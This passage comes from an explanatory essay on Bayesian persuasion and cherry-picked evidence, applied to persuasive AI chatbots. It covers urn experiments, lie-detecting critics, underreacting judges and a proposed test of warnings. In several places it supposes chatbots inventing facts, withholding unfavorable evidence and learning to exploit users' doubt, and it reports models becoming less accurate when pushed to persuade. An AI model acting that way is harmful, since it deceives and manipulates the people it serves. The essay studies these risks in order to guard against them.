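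Some senders were less strategic than that, so Farina and colleagues also calculated the best answer given how senders actually behaved. The table uses the last 15 rounds. The last two columns give the correlation between the urn's true color and the answers, where 0 means receivers learned nothing and 1 means they learned the color exactly.

| Balls drawn | Balls the sender could show | Average overestimate, in percentage points | Correlation for real receivers | Correlation for an ideal receiver |
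|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.7 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 3 | 12.1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Receivers overestimated in every condition, although the overestimate was only borderline significant for three balls picked out of ten. They learned less from three balls picked out of 50 than from a single ball drawn at random.

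Receivers made mistakes of about the same size whether senders cherry-picked balls or hid them. They overestimated by 5 to 12 points when senders cherry-picked, and by 10 to 15 points when a sender who could have shown everything showed nothing. Cherry-picking did more harm overall because senders with many balls did it almost every time. Farina and colleagues can account for the pattern by assuming that some receivers reason correctly and the rest naively infer nothing from what senders leave out.

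A larger pool can help the receiver. An ideal receiver would have learned more from the best three balls out of ten than from all three out of three. A sender with ten balls from a red urn can usually show several As, so a receiver who sees a B and two Cs can infer that the urn is yellow. With 50 balls, almost any sender can show three As, whichever urn the balls came from.

Even the ideal receiver's correlations depended on the scruples of a minority of senders. In the three conditions that Farina and colleagues break down in the paper itself, 9% to 18% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to deceive anyone. They earned less than the others. If every sender had followed the purely selective strategy, the ideal receiver's correlation would have fallen from 0.38 to 0.06 when senders showed one ball out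 of 50, and from 0.39 to 0.22 when they showed three. A chatbot instructed to persuade may have no such scruples, and people whose instincts come from dealing with other people could then trust it too much.

After every round, receivers got feedback showing the urn's color and all the balls the sender had held back. In many conditions they grew more skeptical as the session went on, but they were still overestimating in the second half. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

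### Can a rival persuader make up for a naive receiver?

If people aren't skeptical enough about what a persuader leaves out, someone else could supply it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between persuaders can reduce or even remove the receiver's need for skepticism and background knowledge, if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who also studied competing persuaders, made the condition for full disclosure more exact. At least one persuader must want the truth known, whatever it is.

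Suppose 12 of the 20 facts favor the bus lane and eight don't. A chatbot arguing for the lane shows the 12, and an AI critic arguing against it shows the eight. A listener who takes every fact at face value multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 12 − 8 and arrives at a probability of 0.84. This is the correct answer, and she can reach it without knowing how many facts there were or which side each AI was arguing for.

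However, competing persuaders may leave out the same facts if their interests aren't really opposed. Rival hotel chains might each supply an assistant that points out the other's faults, but neither chain gains by mentioning the cheaper guesthouse next door. Milgrom and Roberts found that in cases like this, competition works only if the receiver is also skeptical. A critic supplied by the chatbot's own operator could leave out the same facts as the chatbot.

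The critics researchers have tested so far were not rivals in this sense, because none was asked to find the facts the chatbot had left out. A critic that sees only the conversation can point out that a case is one-sided, but it may not be able to identify what is missing.

Limited space causes a further problem. If the chatbot and the critic each show five facts, the listener sees five on each side and stays at 0.5. A perfect reasoner would also stay at 0.5, because both sides can almost always find five facts, and the reasoner never learns how many more each side left out.

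In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) propose a way around this for a receiver who averages whatever she sees. In their example, one study in five estimates an effect at 9 and the rest estimate it at 4, so the true average is 5. If one side shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, the receiver concludes that the effect is 6.5.

The proposed solution is to give every study its own slot in advance, with half of the total space for each side. Each side may withhold a study, but that study's slot then stays empty. The side that wants a high number fills a fifth of its slots and the other side fills four-fifths, so 20% of the visible studies are 9s and the average is 5. If each side can instead give its unused space to results that favor it, the average goes back to 6.5.

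The result holds when there are many studies and both sides' studies come from the same population. It suggests that an AI critic should not simply answer the chatbot point for point, because that would make a weak case look as well supported as a strong one. Someone would have to list the relevant studies before either AI chose among them, which is feasible for medical trials but much harder for a conversation about immigration.

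### Where chatbots break the assumptions

Every model in this section assumes that the persuader's facts are true. If the chatbot in the bus lane example invents favorable facts whenever it can't find five, it will always show five, so the listener should stay at 0.5. Assuming the worst about missing facts no longer helps her, because the chatbot can fill any gap with an invented one.

Checking the facts solves only part of this problem. Even if she confirms that all five are genuine, her posterior after a search of 20 should still be 0.51. A fact-checking critic that marked each one "true" could leave her worse off if she took five correct facts as proof of the conclusion.

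The listener also doesn't know how many facts the chatbot passed over. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that it searched five facts or 20. Her estimate should then be 0.53, which is much closer to the 0.51 for a search of 20 than to the 0.88 for a search of five, and well below their midpoint of about 0.70. A search of only five facts rarely turns up five favorable ones, so seeing five makes it about 96% likely that the chatbot searched 20. Even if it really did search only five, her estimate should still be 0.53, because she can't tell.

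*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows how such doubts can hurt the persuader. In its model, the persuader commits to one public test, as the prosecutor did in the courtroom example, but can then run more tests in secret and reveal only the results it likes. The persuader can prove that it is hiding nothing only if the receiver knows the maximum number of secret tests. It can then run that many uninformative tests and disclose them all.

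Whether this matters depends on what the persuader still has to gain. For example, an investor might put in nothing if she thinks a company's chance of success is below one-third, $2,000 if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and $3,000 if it is higher. A public test that leaves her at one-half is not credible on its own. The company could run a second, decisive test and show her the result only if it was good, so she will wonder why she hasn't seen one. The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because the judge already convicts at a 50% chance of guilt and no further test could get the prosecutor more than a conviction. By Dai and colleagues' criterion, he could still win his 60 convictions.

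There may be no definite number of facts that a chatbot left out, because a model that writes from what it learned in training doesn't work through a list that anyone could count. When a model searches the web, its operator could publish a log of the pages it opened, but the log wouldn't show that the model had made no other searches.

A chatbot that concedes a point shouldn't reassure the receiver much either. In Jiang's model, the hedge fund manager sometimes includes bad early returns that he could have cut, because a shorter record would make investors suspect something worse. Rational investors respond no more favorably than if he had left those returns out. A chatbot that mentions one drawback of the bus lane may likewise be mentioning one that doesn't weaken its case.

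Disclosure rules would do little to reduce cherry-picking. Farina and colleagues note that senders with many balls already showed as many as they could, so requiring them to show the maximum would have changed almost nothing. They conclude that letting senders show more evidence always helps the receiver, which is true of an ideal receiver. Their real receivers, however, did slightly worse when senders could show three of 50 balls than when they could show one (0.15 against 0.23), although the difference was not statistically significant.

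Another option they discuss is to take the choice of evidence away from the persuader, as when a recruiter asks every candidate about the same parts of their work history. Similarly, a chatbot user can ask what happened to journey times in each of the last ten cities that built bus lanes, rather than asking for evidence that bus lanes work. She can then check the answers.

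## Would more skepticism bring outcomes back to the Bayesian prediction?

Receivers in laboratory experiments know that persuaders pick their evidence, but they correct for this too little. Making them more skeptical could help, but not in every case. In the judge example, a prosecutor who plays optimally against a Bayesian judge gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, and the judge is right 70% of the time. Economists have worked out how those numbers change if the judge updates badly, if the prosecutor learns how she updates, or if someone catches some of his lies. In some of these cases a skeptical judge does better than a Bayesian one, but in others she does no better than if she had never listened.

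### Misweighing the evidence

In 1980, the economist David Grether proposed a formula for how people really update their beliefs:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. When α and β both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. If β is below 1, the judge underreacts to the evidence. If α is below 1, she gives too little weight to the fact that only 30% of defendants are guilty, an error called *base-rate neglect*.

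De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how to find a persuader's best strategy against a receiver with a rule like this, if he knows the rule. In the judge example, he still has all the guilty defendants come back "guilty", along with some share x of the innocent ones. The likelihood ratio of an accusation is then 1/x, and the judge convicts if (1/x)^β × (3/7)^α is at least 1. The largest share of innocent people he can accuse is therefore:

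x = (3/7)^(α/β)

The table shows the results for four judges. In the last column, an honest expert with no stake in the verdict replaces the prosecutor. The expert is right 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

| Judge | α | β | Convictions per 100 | Right, facing the prosecutor | Right, facing the honest expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 60 | 70% | 80% |
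| Neglects the base rate | 0.5 | 1 | 76 | 54% | 80% |
| Underreacts to evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 43 | 87% | 70% |
| Does both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 70% | 80% |

The judge who neglects the base rate would do better to acquit everyone without a hearing, because she would then be right 70% of the time. Real judges may be like her, since de Clippel and Zhang cite several studies in which judges made errors of this kind.

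The judge who underreacts does better than the Bayesian one because the prosecutor has to bring her stronger evidence. He can now accuse only 13 innocent people per 100 defendants instead of 30. But the same doubt makes her disregard the honest expert. His accusation has a likelihood ratio of 4, which should raise the probability of guilt to 63%. She treats the ratio as 2, arrives at 46%, and acquits, as she would whatever he said.

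Per 100 cases, she reaches 17 more correct verdicts than a Bayesian with the prosecutor and 10 fewer with the expert. Her doubt improves her overall accuracy only if at least 37% of her cases come from the prosecutor.

The fourth judge makes both errors, and in this example they cancel out. Correcting only her base-rate neglect would make her like the third judge, who does better against the prosecutor but worse with the expert. Correcting only her underreaction would raise the prosecutor's convictions to 76.

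None of these judges is naive in the sense used so far. A naive judge convicts everyone if the prosecutor accuses everyone, but a judge who follows Grether's rule acquits. An accusation made against everyone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so under that rule the odds of guilt stay below 1 for any positive α and β. The naive judge is wrong about where the message came from, and a person can make that mistake even with perfect arithmetic.

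### What if the persuader doesn't know how doubtful she is?

The underreacting judge benefits only because the prosecutor adjusts to her. Suppose he wrongly assumes she is Bayesian and accuses 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The evidence is too weak to convince her, so she acquits all 100 defendants. He wins no convictions, and she is right 70% of the time, the same as if he had never investigated.

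A persuader who meets the same kind of receiver repeatedly can learn how she updates. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a persuader who sees only what the receiver does after each message. In the model, the receiver moves some fraction w of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, and the persuader has to discover w.

His best method starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps until she stops responding. The steps are small because he loses the whole sale if the evidence is even slightly too weak, but loses little if it is slightly too strong, since she still does what he wants. If he then resumes from the last level that worked, with much smaller steps, his total loss from having to learn grows with log log T, where T is the number of encounters. This loss barely rises between a thousand encounters and a million. A company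 whose chatbot talks to many similar customers could presumably learn how doubtful they typically are from what they buy.

The persuader's learning can help or hurt the receiver. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a receiver initially gives a claim a 10% probability. She takes a moderate action if she thinks the probability is at least 20%, and an extreme action, the one the persuader wants most, if she thinks it is at least 50%. A persuader who thinks she is Bayesian sends evidence that justifies a probability of 50%.

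- If w is 0.2, that evidence takes her only to 18%, so she does nothing and gains nothing. A persuader who knows w sends evidence that justifies 60%. She reaches 20%, takes the moderate action, and gains 0.33 on average.
- If w is one-third, the evidence meant for a Bayesian takes her to 23%. She takes the moderate action on better evidence than she needed, and gains 0.30. A persuader who knows w gives her just enough evidence, and her gain falls to 0.25.

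Being understood by the persuader therefore helps her if he would otherwise fail to convince her, and hurts her if he would otherwise tell her more than he had to.

This linear model is useful here because a warning that halves every attitude shift is the same thing as setting w to 0.5. For the judge, the results against a prosecutor who knows w are:

| Fraction of the correct shift | Convictions per 100 | Judge is right |
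|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 60 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 70% |

The best and worst levels of doubt are close together. At 0.3, the prosecutor has to bring nearly perfect evidence. At 0.25, even conclusive proof of guilt raises her estimate only from 30% to 47.5%, so she acquits every defendant. The cutoff is 2/7, or about 0.29. The honest expert's evidence is weaker than proof, so she would start ignoring him much sooner, once a warning removed more than about 40% of her response.

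De Clippel and Zhang find a similar pattern for a shopper who has to decide whether a product suits her. If she is Bayesian, the seller's optimal demonstration leads her to buy too often. A moderate bias against the product forces the seller to recommend it only when it is a good match, but if the bias is strong enough, she never buys.

De Clippel and Zhang also give an example where the persuader gains from the receiver's doubt. Abe gathers information on a new venture for his manager, who will then give the job to him or his colleague Bob, or drop the idea. Very good news would lead her to choose Bob, so Abe has to keep his report vague. If she underreacts by a tenth, he can safely tell her more, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The manager gains too, because their interests coincide once she has picked him. De Clippel and Zhang prove that for a large class of updating rules,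 including Bayes' rule, no rule is better for persuaders than another in every situation.

Pan and colleagues prove that a receiver with linear doubt never does worse on average by listening to the persuader than by ignoring them. But this doesn't mean that more information is always better for her than less. Whitmeyer (2024) shows that for questions with more than two possible answers, the only continuous rules in a broad class that guarantee this are Bayes' rule and never changing one's mind.

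### Persuading in stages

People who don't follow Bayes' rule may react differently to information that arrives in pieces, as it does in a conversation. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) shows that a prosecutor can further exploit a judge's base-rate neglect by presenting his case in steps, because she forgets part of the base rate each time she updates.

Take the judge with α = 0.5. The prosecutor first presents evidence that has no bearing on guilt. The judge updates anyway, giving the base rate an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1, and her estimate of guilt rises from 30% to about 40%. When the prosecutor then runs his real investigation, she underweights the base rate a second time. He can now accuse 81% of the innocent defendants and get 87 convictions per 100 defendants, up from 76, and the judge decides only 43% of cases correctly.

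Repeated messages can also overcome underreaction. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026), a persuader gains from sending a series of messages when the receiver moves only part of the way toward the correct posterior each time. Suppose w is 0.2, so the judge moves a fifth of the way. Conclusive proof raises her belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to 44%, which isn't enough for a conviction. A second conclusive test raises it to 55%, and she convicts.

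Here repetition corrects her excessive doubt, and an honest expert could use it just as effectively as a prosecutor. But a prosecutor can also use repetition to exploit her. At w = 0.5, she still gives a defendant cleared by the first test a 15% chance of being guilty, although the prosecutor knows he is innocent. A second test designed to exploit that suspicion would lead her to convict about two more innocent people per 100 defendants.

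These theorems describe idealized receivers, and neither paper tests them on people. Still, they give a reason to worry about warnings that were tested in conversations of a few minutes. If a warning makes people underreact to each message, a chatbot may be able to regain some of its lost influence by talking for longer.

### A critic that catches lies

An AI critic differs from doubt because it reacts only to false statements. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a critic that catches each lie with a fixed probability p and never flags a true statement. The persuader knows p and chooses his strategy accordingly.

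Suppose the prosecutor accuses all 30 guilty defendants and a share x of the 70 innocent ones. The critic exposes some of the false accusations, leaving 70 × x × (1 − p) that nobody has flagged. The Bayesian judge convicts on an unflagged accusation as long as at least half of such accusations are true, so the prosecutor can go up to:

70 × x × (1 − p) = 30, or x = (3/7) / (1 − p)

As p rises, the prosecutor raises x to make up for the lies the critic catches, so the number of unflagged false accusations stays at 30. He can do this until p = 4/7, or about 57%, when x reaches 1 and he is accusing every innocent person. Up to that point, the critic doesn't change how many people the judge convicts or how often she is right.

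| Share of lies caught | False accusations per 100 | Convictions, Bayesian judge | Bayesian judge is right | Convictions, naive judge | Naive judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 60 | 70% | 100 | 30% |
| 25% | 40 | 60 | 70% | 82.5 | 47.5% |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 70% | 65 | 65% |
| 57% | 70 | 60 | 70% | 60 | 70% |
| 80% | 67 | 47 | 83% | 44 | 86% |

The table's second column is for the Bayesian judge. The naive judge believes the critic's flags and takes every unflagged message at face value, so the prosecutor always accuses all 100 defendants. Because he can't lie any more than that, the naive judge benefits from every lie the critic catches. A mediocre critic therefore helps people who trust too much, but not those who already discount messages correctly.

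When the critic catches more than 57% of lies, the naive judge does slightly better than the Bayesian one, because the prosecutor can exploit the Bayesian judge's suspicion of unflagged claims. For example, when the critic catches 80% of lies, the prosecutor calls 17 of the 30 guilty defendants innocent. If the critic catches one of these lies, that proves the defendant guilty. If it doesn't, the Bayesian judge knows that an unflagged "innocent" is as likely to be a lie as the truth, so she convicts anyway. The naive judge would acquit, so the tactic wouldn't work on her.

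The 57% threshold depends on the prior probability of guilt. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, the critic would have to catch 89% of the lies before it helped a Bayesian judge at all. The less likely the persuader's claim is to be true beforehand, the larger the share of lies a critic has to catch to be useful.

Min and Ederer show that with more than two states or messages, lie detection doesn't change either side's payoff, however good it is. For example, the prosecutor could use an exaggeration that is false about every defendant, such as "a dozen people saw him do it." If he says this about the 30 guilty and 30 of the innocent, the critic flags it equally often for both groups, so the judge learns nothing about guilt from a flag. Similarly, a fact-checker may correctly mark a chatbot's statistic as wrong without giving the reader any reason to think the policy it supports is bad.

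The result also depends on whether the persuader can commit to a rule. If he can sometimes break it secretly, better detection can make the receiver worse off over part of the range. His unflagged claims may have been too unreliable for her to act on. A better critic makes them just credible enough that she does act on them, and he gets the benefit.

Persuaders don't usually know exactly how often a critic will catch them. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) represents this uncertainty as a range of possible detection rates. A prosecutor who feared a high rate would presumably lie less than the table suggests, so a critic may do more good if its success rate is secret.

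Existing experiments tested critics against chatbots that had no chance to adapt. Suppose a critic catches half of all lies and the prosecutor sticks to his original 30 false accusations. Convictions then fall from 60 to 45, and the judge is right 85% of the time. In an experiment, this would look like a large success. But if the prosecutor then raises his false accusations to 60, the benefit disappears. By contrast, an underreacting judge's doubt helps her only if the prosecutor adapts, in which case she gets 17 more verdicts per 100 right.

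### How people play these games

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested Bayesian persuasion on people, and one treatment reproduced the judge and prosecutor example. The sender first announced how often they would send each message in each state. They then learned the state and could secretly revise the plan. A computer used the announced plan with a known probability and the revision otherwise, so the researchers could vary the sender's power to commit from none to complete. In some treatments senders could lie, and in others they could withhold information but not lie.

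People responded to commitment in the directions the theory predicts. Receivers relied more on the announced plan when it was more likely to be binding. As commitment increased, senders who could lie conveyed more information, and senders who could withhold information but not lie conveyed less.

With full commitment, the theory predicts that senders who can lie and senders who can't will be equally informative, but in the experiment those who couldn't lie were more informative. Fréchette and colleagues concluded that receivers' errors in updating could not explain the difference. Some senders seem to have been "commitment blind", meaning that they played as if their announcement didn't bind them. A prosecutor who behaved this way would accuse every defendant, and a judge who noticed would acquit them all.

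In a further treatment, Fréchette and colleagues changed the payoffs so that receivers needed to be more certain before it was worth doing what the sender wanted. Senders shifted toward more informative strategies, as the theory predicts. In the model, doubt helps the judge because the sender responds this way. However, the payoffs gave these receivers a good reason to demand more evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether senders would respond the same way to people who were suspicious because of a warning.

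Human persuaders also miss some opportunities to benefit from lying. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had people record true and false video messages about news events. The senders overestimated how much more believable their true messages would be than their false ones. Most senders whose task was to persuade told the truth even when they had a financial incentive to lie, while most of those with a different task followed the incentive and lied. If a language model were trained with rewards for changing people's minds, nothing in that training would favor the senders' mistaken belief, so experiments with human senders may underestimate how well AI persuaders will adapt.

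The evidence on how receivers update doesn't support a single pair of values for α and β. Azrieli and Das describe underreaction to new information as well documented. Pan and colleagues' literature review covers that result, base-rate neglect, and recent work by Ba, Bohren and Imas that finds both overreaction and underreaction. Receivers were too trusting in older experiments, such as one by Cai and Wang, that let senders say anything they liked.

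Farina and colleagues' urn experiment suggests that misjudging the persuader is a separate problem from misweighing evidence. The two urns were equally likely at the start, and if the sender was fully strategic, an A picked from 50 balls had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Grether's rule then gives an answer of about 50% for any α and β, but receivers said 64%. Some senders were not fully strategic, which justifies a few of the extra 14 points. The rest looks like the naive judge's mistake, and people who make it need to learn how the sender chose the ball. Telling them to trust evidence less in general would lower their answer, but it would also lower their answer for a ball drawn at random, which they already judged correctly.

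Experiments with language models as receivers can't settle which errors people make, because simulated receivers were a poor guide to human ones in the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Wachowiak and colleagues. Simulations can still show which strategies a persuader might discover. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), models play out the prosecutor's problem in ordinary language. In one case, the prosecutor openly presents security footage placing the defendant near his home at the time of the crime, along with ambiguous evidence such as cash found in the house.

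### When is half the shift closer to the right answer?

If a warning halves the shift in a person's opinion, it brings her closer to the correct belief only if the correct shift is less than three-quarters of the original one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure cut the average shift from 13.1 points to 6.3. This made people's average opinion more accurate if the facts they heard justified a shift of less than 9.7 points, the midpoint, and less accurate if the facts justified a larger one. Nobody knows the correct shift, and for opinions about policy there may not be one.

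The urn experiment shows how much this matters because its correct answers are known. Halving the response to a single A drawn at random would have turned a correct answer of 82% into 66%, an error of 16 points. Halving the response to an A picked from 50 balls would have lowered the answer from 64% to 57% and cut the error from 14 points to 7. A warning that halved both responses would therefore have harmed the first person and helped the second, but an experiment that measured only the size of the shift would have counted both as successes.

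More skepticism therefore restores the Bayesian prediction only if people trust a persuader too much and the added doubt roughly offsets the excess. The laboratory evidence suggests that excess trust is likely when persuaders select from a lot of material, as a chatbot arguing a political case does. The evidence that half is the right amount to remove is weaker. The Bayesian prediction is also a strange target if the aim is good decisions, because the prosecutor's evidence doesn't improve the Bayesian judge's verdicts but helps her more doubtful colleague get 17 more right per 100.

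That gain probably doesn't carry over to conversations with chatbots, because doubt improves the evidence only when people can tell good evidence from bad. The doubtful judge can see how the prosecutor designed his investigation, so he can win her over only by designing a better one. A chatbot's user sees only the claims, so if she becomes harder to convince, the chatbot can respond with claims that look stronger. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models became less accurate when prompts and training pushed them to be more persuasive.

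### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether a warning moves people toward the Bayesian answer, researchers need to be able to calculate that answer, so they need to give participants cases with a known prior and advisers of known quality. The following design uses numbers close to the judge's.

Participants judge a series of invented defendants, knowing that 30% are guilty. They earn more for accurate answers. In each case, an AI adviser argues for a verdict in ordinary conversation, and the participant then gives a verdict and a probability of guilt. Honest advisers report the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. Biased advisers accuse all of the guilty and 50 out of every 70 innocent defendants. Half of the participants see a warning like those in the political experiments.

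After an accusation, the correct probability of guilt is 63% if the adviser is honest and 37.5% if he is biased. If half of the advisers are honest and half are biased, and a participant can't tell which type she has, the correct probability is 46%. The last three rows of the table are invented results that show what to look for.

| | After an honest accusation | After a biased accusation |
|---|---|---|
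| Correct answer if the adviser's type is known | 63% | 37.5% |
| Correct answer if it isn't | 46% | 46% |
| Without a warning | 65% | 65% |
| With a warning that only adds doubt | 48% | 48% |
| With a warning that improves discrimination | 62% | 42% |

The warning that only adds doubt halves the shift from the 30% prior, which happens to bring people close to the best answer they could give without knowing the adviser's type. But if nine in ten advisers were honest, the best answer would be 58%, and the same warning would make people too doubtful. Researchers should therefore vary the share of biased advisers and tell participants what it is. Participants who know the share have no reason to change their answers when they see a general notice that AI can be biased, so any change would be a reaction to the notice itself.

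In a second stage, some of the biased advisers would see the verdicts after each block of cases and could then change which defendants they accuse. The others would keep their original rule. To benefit from the judge's kind of doubt, participants would also need to see each adviser's past record of true and false accusations. Showing this record to half of the participants would test whether doubt produces better evidence only when people can check the evidence's quality.

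Two further groups would get a critic, one that catches 50% of lies and one that catches 80%. If people are Bayesian, the theory predicts that a fully adapted persuader would get 60 convictions per 100 with no critic, 60 with the weaker critic and 47 with the stronger one. If they are naive, it predicts 100, 65 and 44. These predictions differ enough that even a rough experiment could distinguish them, as long as the advisers had enough rounds to find their best strategy.

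The comparison between warned and unwarned people would need more participants. If each person judged one case, the researchers would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in correct verdicts from 80% to 70% with honest advisers. They would need fewer people if each person judged several cases. Even 290 per group is small compared with the political experiments, some of which recruited thousands.

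Judging invented defendants is very different from judging housing policy, and people may reason more carefully when they see explicit probabilities. A follow-up could use real questions whose recorded answers few people know, such as whether rents in a particular city rose in the two years after it relaxed its zoning rules. The researchers would have no exact posterior to compare people with, but they could instruct chatbots to argue for the true answer in some conversations and the false one in others, then check whether warned participants ended up closer to the truth.
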